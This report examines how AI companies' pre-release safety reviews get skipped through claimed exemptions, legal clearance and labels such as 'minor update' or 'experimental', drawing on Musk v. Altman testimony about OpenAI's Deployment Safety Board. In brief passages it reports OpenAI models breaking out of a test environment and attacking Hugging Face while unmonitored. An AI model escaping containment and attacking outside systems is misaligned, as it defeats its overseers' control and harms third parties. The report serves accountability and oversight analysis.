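# How AI companies' internal safety reviews are bypassed by claimed exemptions and appeals to legal advice

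## What an internal safety review is and who decides

An internal safety review is a set of tests and approvals that an AI company runs on its own model before releasing it or putting it to a new use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run them. Staff test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, or attack well-defended computer systems without human guidance. If it could, the company should hold the model back until it has safeguards that reduce the risk.

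Each company publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what must be in place before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind. Anthropic adopted its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' documents, lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that the companies intend some internal and external oversight of whether they follow their own rules. Companies usually publish a system card with each new model, which reports on the safety tests and safeguards.

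The companies write, interpret and amend these frameworks themselves, and a framework has no effect on a model unless someone applies it to that model. A bypass is a release that goes ahead without the review the company's own rules require. One way to bypass a review is to claim an exemption, which means stating that the review does not apply to the model, or to a particular version, use or stage of it.

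### One model's path through OpenAI's review

OpenAI describes its steps in some detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it is now rewriting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building. But when OpenAI rated its new Astra model two weeks later in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 version, so this section follows that version.

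When OpenAI trains a new model, someone must first decide whether the framework covers it. It does if the release has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release to the public and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. A big change in how people can use an old model also counts, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), as does a small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision. OpenAI does not say who makes the first decision or who decides that a case is unclear.

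OpenAI then tests the model in the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly adds to an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Staff run automated tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. SAG can also ask for slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies by outsiders.

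The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. If SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the rating is for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra appears to have reached it before the update.

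OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can now recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group has to make. Leadership can decide without SAG's participation, because the framework gives SAG no power to "filibuster".

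That last rule is reasonable, because without it a panel could block a launch simply by not meeting, a veto nobody had given it. But the rule also means that the person receiving the advice can dismiss the advisers at will, and that a release decision made without their advice can comply with the framework.

The directors are the last level of oversight. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes the committee's power more strongly, saying that the SSC can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with state attorneys general also concern those powers. The published procedure does not require the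 two reports to reach the SSC before a release, so the committee sees what leadership shows it and whatever else it thinks to request.

OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. For release decisions, it refers back to the procedure just described, but its scope is different because it depends on legal definitions, including thresholds of computing power. It counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause at least about 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the other framework. Anyone who says a model is "out of scope" therefore needs to specify which document they mean. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material changes go to the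 SSC.

Release is also no longer the only stage at which safety review matters. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to turn that into rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. At each added stage, someone has to decide whether a check applies.

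### The dispute over the preparedness team

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI does not specify who writes the Capabilities Report, which includes test results and goes to SAG. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI was more specific and assigned the research, evaluations and monitoring to a Preparedness team, which sent regular reports to SAG. In February 2025, OpenAI still described that team as the one that identified, forecast and measured potential catastrophic risks.

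In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), summarising the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biology and cyber. Constantin added that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

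On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web added the denial to its article and conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

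Both accounts have senior people owning the work subject by subject, but they differ on whether a team still exists above those people. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because nobody has published an organisation chart. A "Head of Preparedness" was among the officials who could propose changes to OpenAI's May 2026 framework, but that was before the reported change. SAG still seems to exist. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to SAG, the SSC and a Mission Advisory Council as the bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. They also asked for clear written procedures for working with outside safety organisations.

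The practical difference for a review is whether one person or group can say that a given model's testing is complete. Three subject leads can each truthfully report that their own part is done or was not needed. Someone still has to judge whether the testing as a whole is complete, and if OpenAI is right, that person is now Jain.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the company's safety policy works in practice. Under the version of the policy adopted in October 2024, this officer and the CEO both received the capability report and decided together whether to proceed. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees with the power to elect a majority of the directors. The directors therefore received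 both documents without having to ask for them, which OpenAI's procedure does not provide for.

The policy has changed a good deal since. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Much of it covers the scope, timing and contents of Risk Reports, what the company may redact, and how outsiders review them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these reports go further than system cards because Anthropic must also give its reasons for continuing. They cover both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly the risk one more model adds when competitors already have similar ones. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external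 review* (2026) reported that since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer.

OpenAI may similarly lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, say publicly what it is doing, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI does not require a special board vote for that decision.

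A company can also get a model past its safety rules by changing them, so it matters who can approve changes. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* records Anthropic's 2023 commitment that its board must approve any change after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, as with releases.

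Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors answer to public shareholders. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left approval of the response to a dangerous capability to corporate bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders could not tell from this wording which council would decide on a particular model.

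### Directors, officers and who can sue them

A company's directors sit on its board. They supervise the business and hire and fire the CEO, but they meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know from management. The officers, including the CEO and the general counsel (the chief lawyer), run the company day to day. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. Exceptions include Anthropic, because of its Trust, and OpenAI, where a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's board.

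Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, as many big American companies are, and Delaware law places two basic duties on directors and officers. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith. Good faith matters most for safety reviews, because a director who knowingly ignores a responsibility can breach the duty of loyalty without any personal gain. The good-faith requirement is also the source of the oversight duty, which requires a good-faith effort to have a reporting system and act on its warnings.

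When directors or officers breach these duties, the injured party is usually the company, and the directors decide whether it sues. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. The shareholder must normally ask the board to sue first, or show that asking would be futile because too many of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. A member of the public whom a model has harmed may have other claims but cannot bring a derivative suit.

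Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. The charter of such a company names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This makes it easier for a board to legally justify delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. But only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests.

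### Three ways to miss a gate

A CEO can openly overrule a safety review by releasing a model after the reviewers have finished their work and advised against release. At OpenAI this would not be a bypass, since the CEO has the final say. The record would include two reports, SAG's recommendation and reasoning (which OpenAI promises to document), and the CEO's contrary decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and a director who asks for the full record will see that the CEO went against SAG's advice.

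A company can also release a model that has failed the safety standard itself, for example because the model has crossed the High threshold and its safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk. People could disagree about how far a CEO's power to accept remaining risk extends in such a case. But the people who produced the failing result know about it, and someone would have to withhold or misdescribe it to keep it from the board.

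Or someone can say that the gate does not apply. The model is only a minor update, or the launch is only a limited trial, or the lawyers have looked at it. The review never starts, so nobody writes a Capabilities Report and SAG has nothing to advise on. OpenAI's promise to keep records covers reports made to SAG and SAG's decisions, so there may be nothing to keep. The SSC could demand a report, but it would have to know that one was missing. The whole trace may be a remark in a meeting or a line in a chat message. (The joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel of 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board, is where the public record comes closest to a case of this kind.)

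Many claimed exemptions are justified, because companies ship small updates constantly and a full review of each would use up the testers' time for little gain in safety. But false exemptions are hard to tell from justified ones, since neither leaves a review on file. SAG rules on ambiguous cases, and any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, which the company promises to track and investigate. Both protections depend on somebody noticing a problem and raising it.

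The Hugging Face breach is a related case, though nobody needed to claim an exemption. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do, an error the monitoring might have corrected.

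## The disputed legal clearance at OpenAI in 2023

The best public evidence of a claimed exemption comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused OpenAI, its CEO Sam Altman, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. OpenAI's safety record and Altman's honesty both became issues, so former insiders testified about reviews that outsiders would otherwise have heard little about.

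Two of those insiders described the same claim from 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had made the claim to her. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had included it in a memo to other directors, but he knew of it only through Murati.

### The joint review panel

The claim concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) described the panel in its response to the UK government ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies had set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that met a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include building the model into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Part of the reviewers' job was to find out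 what the model could do.

Microsoft pointed out that the companies had done this well before any regulation or outside commitment required it. Review by the DSB was therefore company policy, and anyone who wanted to skip it had only to persuade colleagues that the policy did not apply.

The model in the 2023 dispute was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4. Microsoft wrote that the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, so a busy executive might well have believed that the lawyers saw no need for another review. That would have been harder to believe about an entirely new model.

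### Murati's check with Kwon

On 6 May 2026, jurors watched a recording of Murati's sworn pretrial deposition. As Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then spoke to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered no.

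By Murati's account, the attempted bypass failed because she checked with the supposed source of the clearance. If she had taken Altman's word, OpenAI could have released the model without a DSB review.

Murati was in a good position to stop the model from skipping review. She could speak to Kwon directly, and she had the authority to send the model to the DSB. She did not need to settle which of the two men was right. Once their accounts differed, she treated the review as required, which at worst meant an unnecessary review. A more junior employee who heard the same thing from the CEO might not have felt able to check it with the company's top lawyer.

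But Murati's testimony does not establish what Kwon told Altman. She heard each man's statement, but the reports do not indicate that she was present when they spoke to each other. Kwon might have told Altman plainly that the model needed a review. He might have said something narrower that Altman took as a clearance, or the two might never have discussed it. Peters summed up the testimony as an accusation that Altman lied, though Murati's own word for the difference between the two accounts was "misalignment". Peters's reading of her answer is a natural one, but a lie requires that Altman knew his statement was false, and Murati could only infer that.

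She was less guarded about Altman's general conduct. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes her, via Reuters, as worried that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays a reporter's note that Murati paused for a long time before saying that by autumn 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other.

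Murati has interests that could bias her account. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She also supplied much of the material that Sutskever used against Altman, and The Verge (2026) found that much of the trial evidence about the firing centred on her. But she wanted Altman back after the directors removed him, criticised how they had done it, and told the court that her complaints were entirely about management, which suggests that she did not simply want him gone. Others could also contradict her account if it were false, because Kwon knows what he told Altman and records should show whether the DSB reviewed the model.

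### What Altman, Kwon and OpenAI have said

Neither Altman nor Kwon appears to have publicly answered Murati's account of the DSB conversation. Altman testified at the trial, and Axios reported that Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner, another former director. Outside court, when The Verge asked Altman why he thought the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

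OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying that Musk was trying to undermine a leading competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives, even if OpenAI described them fairly, have no bearing on what Altman told Murati in 2023. The closest OpenAI came to responding to the DSB claim was seven months before the trial, when one of its lawyers questioned Sutskever about his memo.

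### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. In 2023 he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support concerns he had already raised. The memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever thought the right response was to fire him. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

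Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, directed Sutskever to a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He confirmed that every screenshot in it had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about what Eddy called "the Turbo matter". When Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever said only that he got the information from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, though he said he had thought he knew at the time.

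Eddy then asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." When she asked if relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he declined to call it one. He said secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but it was "an invitation for further investigation."

Those answers weaken Sutskever as a witness to the DSB claim but have little effect on Murati's account. His memo does not independently support her testimony on this point, because both come from her, though news reports tend to present them as supporting each other. The memo does show that Murati was already making the accusation in 2023, before Musk sued and before she had a competing company to promote, so she did not invent it for the trial. Any messages from Altman or Kwon in the screenshots would be better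 evidence than anyone's recollection.

Eddy also asked whether Sutskever was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and if he had already left the legal post, another lawyer could have given a clearance without his knowledge. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* describes him as still heading the legal department then. The memo's heading about "Jason's Opinion" also counts against the idea that the clearance came from another lawyer, since it suggests that Altman had relied on Kwon's view in particular.

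The rest of the cross-examination showed that little checking went into the memo. Sutskever had passed on a story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran. He had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had, and he did not recall the directors discussing the idea.

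As far as Sutskever knew, the directors received an accusation about Kwon's opinion and none of them asked Kwon about it. They may have held back because they had begun to think about removing Altman as CEO and were keeping their discussions from him. Kwon was one of Altman's senior executives, so calling him could have revealed those discussions. Murati could check more easily because the release was still pending and she was asking an ordinary work question about a model she was responsible for.

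Sutskever thought the process behind the firing had been rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. He too had interests in the matter. He had founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, but still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers.

### The three GPT-4 features

About a year before the Turbo dispute, by one account, Altman gave the directors themselves wrong information about the DSB. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, spoke to insiders for a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which covers the same events, she found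 out by asking for the documentation.

Altman reportedly said that the review had taken place and that the features had passed. Nobody said that the review was unnecessary. A director can check a claim of approval fairly easily, because an approval ought to be documented, and Toner could ask for three such documents. If someone had instead claimed legal clearance, there would have been no approval to ask for, and the directors would have had to go to the lawyers.

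Even if the statement about approval was false, OpenAI would have bypassed the review only by releasing one of the other two features without the DSB's agreement. Altman could have made an honest mistake about which features had passed, though a CEO who tells directors that a safety panel has approved something should have checked.

Hagey's reporting is not sworn evidence, but lawyers asked Sutskever about some of it in his deposition. They showed him her March 2025 article in the Journal about Altman's firing, and he said he had not spoken to her for it. He agreed with a passage saying that he had been waiting for the right mix of directors before trying to replace Altman. He disagreed with another saying that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Neither answer bears directly on the three features.

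Toner made a broader complaint in her own name in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks since the firing. She accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. According to Silicon UK, she said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", so the directors could hardly know how well those processes were working or what might need to change. She was not under oath in that interview, but she later gave a deposition in Musk's lawsuit, and jurors saw a recording of it.

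In The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her description limits what these episodes can show about danger, because the board's reviews were uneven in quality and a model that missed one was not necessarily unsafe.

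### Microsoft's test in India

In the other episode from that winter, Microsoft reportedly tested the still unreleased GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman then sat through a six-hour board meeting without mentioning the test, and an independent director learned of it only afterwards, when an employee brought it up in a hallway. Windows Central and other outlets have repeated the story, but they took it from the Journal and so add no independent support.

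Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on its AGI readiness team, and left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it. It isn't clear whether she saw this happen or learned of it from colleagues.

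Campbell thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the safety process once models became more powerful. She did not think this model had posed a huge risk. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, similarly said that a review has to happen if the rules call for one. Schizer was a paid expert witness for Musk's side giving his opinion on OpenAI's duties, so his testimony is not evidence of what happened in India.

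When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell, she agreed that the company probably needed a lot of money to pursue its goal and that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's. These concessions were awkward for Musk, but they have no bearing on the missing review. TechCrunch reports no challenge to her testimony about India.

Microsoft's statements are harder to reconcile. In February 2023, when users were reporting strange behaviour from the new Bing chatbot, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the chatbot was being publicly tested there in November 2022. The spokesperson's account of how the tests began does not show which model Microsoft was using two years later. Microsoft's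 submission to the UK government said that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4. Both that statement and Campbell's account could be true if the review came after the India test and before the general release.

By Microsoft's own description of the rules, a model that met the thresholds needed review before downstream deployment. Putting GPT-4 into a search engine that the public was using looks like deployment, even as a test. If Campbell and Hagey are right, the test bypassed the review, whereas the GPT-4 Turbo claim did not lead to a bypass. Campbell's testimony, as reported, does not mention anyone claiming an exemption for the test. Microsoft may have thought that a small trial did not count, or one of the companies may have failed to bring the model to the panel.

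Unlike an internal panel, the joint DSB depended on two companies to bring it what needed review. Once Microsoft had a copy of the model, it could go ahead without the DSB even if OpenAI's staff followed every rule.

### What reached the directors

The nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee the business beneath it. McCauley testified that their main way of overseeing it was in question because they had little confidence that the information they received was good enough for informed decisions. Toner said in her deposition that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little and had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned that it heard nothing before the launch. Musk's team called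 Zilis as a witness and his lawyers represented her, but on this point she agreed with directors who had no such connection to him.

This helps explain why the India test mattered to the directors even though the model was not especially dangerous. It does not show that OpenAI should have sent ChatGPT to the DSB or that it failed to. The directors had learned of the test by chance, from an employee who had no obligation to tell them, and it had not come up in a six-hour meeting with the CEO. After that, they had little reason to assume the reviews were going well when management said nothing.

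TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023. Toner said they fired him for a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, rather than for any single act. The directors' announcement said his failure to be "consistently candid" with them had made it harder for them to do their job. Within days most of the staff had sided with Altman, and Microsoft was working to bring him back. He returned under a new board, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat, according to Fortune. A law firm then investigated the firing for the new board.

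### What the court decided

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The court dismissed the case because Musk had filed it too late, so no court has decided whether Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model, what Kwon had said, or whether Microsoft skipped a review in India. A ruling on the merits might not have settled those questions either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, and the DSB evidence was only part of that argument.

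The evidence for the main claims varies a good deal. "Firsthand" in the table means that the person saw or heard the thing described.

| Claim | Who made it | Under oath? | Firsthand? | Disputed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman said the legal department had decided that a new model did not need DSB review | Murati | Yes | Yes | No direct public reply from Altman or Kwon is known |
| Kwon's account did not match Altman's | Murati | Yes | Yes for what each man told her; apparently not for what they told each other | No direct public reply from Altman or Kwon is known |
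| The model went through the DSB anyway | Murati | Yes | Yes, she says she made sure of it | Nobody known; Sutskever did not know either way |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Sutskever, in his 2023 memo | The memo was unsworn; he answered questions about it under oath | No, he relied on Murati | OpenAI's lawyer challenged his basis for it |
| Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Hagey, citing insiders | No | Not Hagey; Toner reportedly asked for the documents herself | No specific reply known |
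| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes several times | Toner, in a 2024 podcast | No | Yes, as a director who received it | No specific reply known |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the DSB had reviewed it | Campbell; also Hagey | Campbell yes, Hagey no | Unclear for Campbell; no for Hagey | Microsoft said in February 2023 that its India chat tests began with "earlier models" |
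| Altman and Brockman did not mention the India test at a long board meeting | Hagey, citing insiders | No | No | No specific reply known |
| The directors could not trust the information they received | McCauley | Yes | Yes | No specific reply known |

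## How a model is declared outside the review

According to Murati, Altman's reason for skipping the review was that the lawyers had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need one. A company can also exempt a model by calling it too weak to need review, a minor update or an experiment, or by saying that only staff will use it. Or it can release the model and promise the safety report for later.

In 2025, OpenAI used these descriptions for GPT-4.1 and deep research, and Google used them for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out without a system card, which Google calls a model card. None is a proven bypass, because a missing card does not show outsiders whether the company skipped the review itself. OpenAI said it had tested deep research before release, and Google said the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's reported reply about GPT-4.1 dealt only with the card.

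### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the company said the models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo explained the missing safety report by saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "every frontier model" the company plans to release, but OpenAI gives only examples there (o1 and o3) and doesn't define the term. OpenAI dated the framework 15 April, a day after GPT-4.1's release, and described the release of o3 and o4-mini later that week as the first under it. GPT-4.1 therefore fell under the December 2023 version, which may have been stricter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned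 models (existing models that a company has trained further). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported his criticism and a broader one from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models.

"Frontier" is also a relative term. If it means the most capable models available, each advance moves more models outside the rule, even though they are as dangerous as before.

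OpenAI could have made the better argument that GPT-4.1 was probably below the High threshold because it was weaker than o3 and o4-mini, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found within days to be below High in all three areas. But a model with weaker capabilities can still be easier to misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and this one does not show that GPT-4.1 could cause a catastrophe, but readers would look for this sort of weakness in a system card.

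Anthropic faced a similar question in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

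### "A minor update"

OpenAI's 2025 framework exempts small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) unless they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Under a footnote, models derived from one already found to be below High capability ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly.

A company usually discovers an unexpected rise by testing, so if nobody runs even a quick test, the exemption rests on a guess about what the test would have found. Small changes also add up. Ten successive updates may each look minor compared with the one before, even though the tenth is very different from the last model reviewed in full. The right comparison is therefore with that last fully reviewed model.

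A company can also give a model a partial review instead of a full one or none. OpenAI published a system card addendum for GPT-5.1, an update to GPT-5, with new baseline safety measurements. By then it had expanded its standard pre-release tests to cover unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, so even a routine update went through tests that GPT-5 may not have faced at launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations that the company may run when it updates a model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised report.

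### "Experimental" and "preview"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, labeled "experimental" at first. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google was promoting it as its most capable model yet. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn mention no exception for experimental models in any of these promises.

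Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. A footnote to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* says that the company released an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "as an experimental model only", apparently to explain why the model has no card.

On 2 April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch, and put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. The card describes the model both as the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series, which could justify a light review, and as Google's most advanced model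 for complex tasks, which could justify a thorough one.

That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, Fortune (2025) reported. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer had argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had evaluated the model at all. Google's assurances partly answer that complaint, but they included no results that outsiders could check.

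A limited trial can be a good safety measure, since a company can watch how a few people use a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This reasoning depends on having few users and being able to withdraw the model easily, so it hardly applies to a model that the company is promoting to the public as its best. A trial also does not have to delay the paperwork. OpenAI (2025) published a system card with GPT-4.5 when it released the model as a "research preview" in February of that year.

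### Internal use and partners

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different rules for models that only staff will use, depending on the danger. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High for biological weapons needs safeguards against misuse only before external release, which makes sense if the expected attacker is a member of the public. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Both "large-scale" and "some cases" are vague enough that someone could say a particular use does not count.

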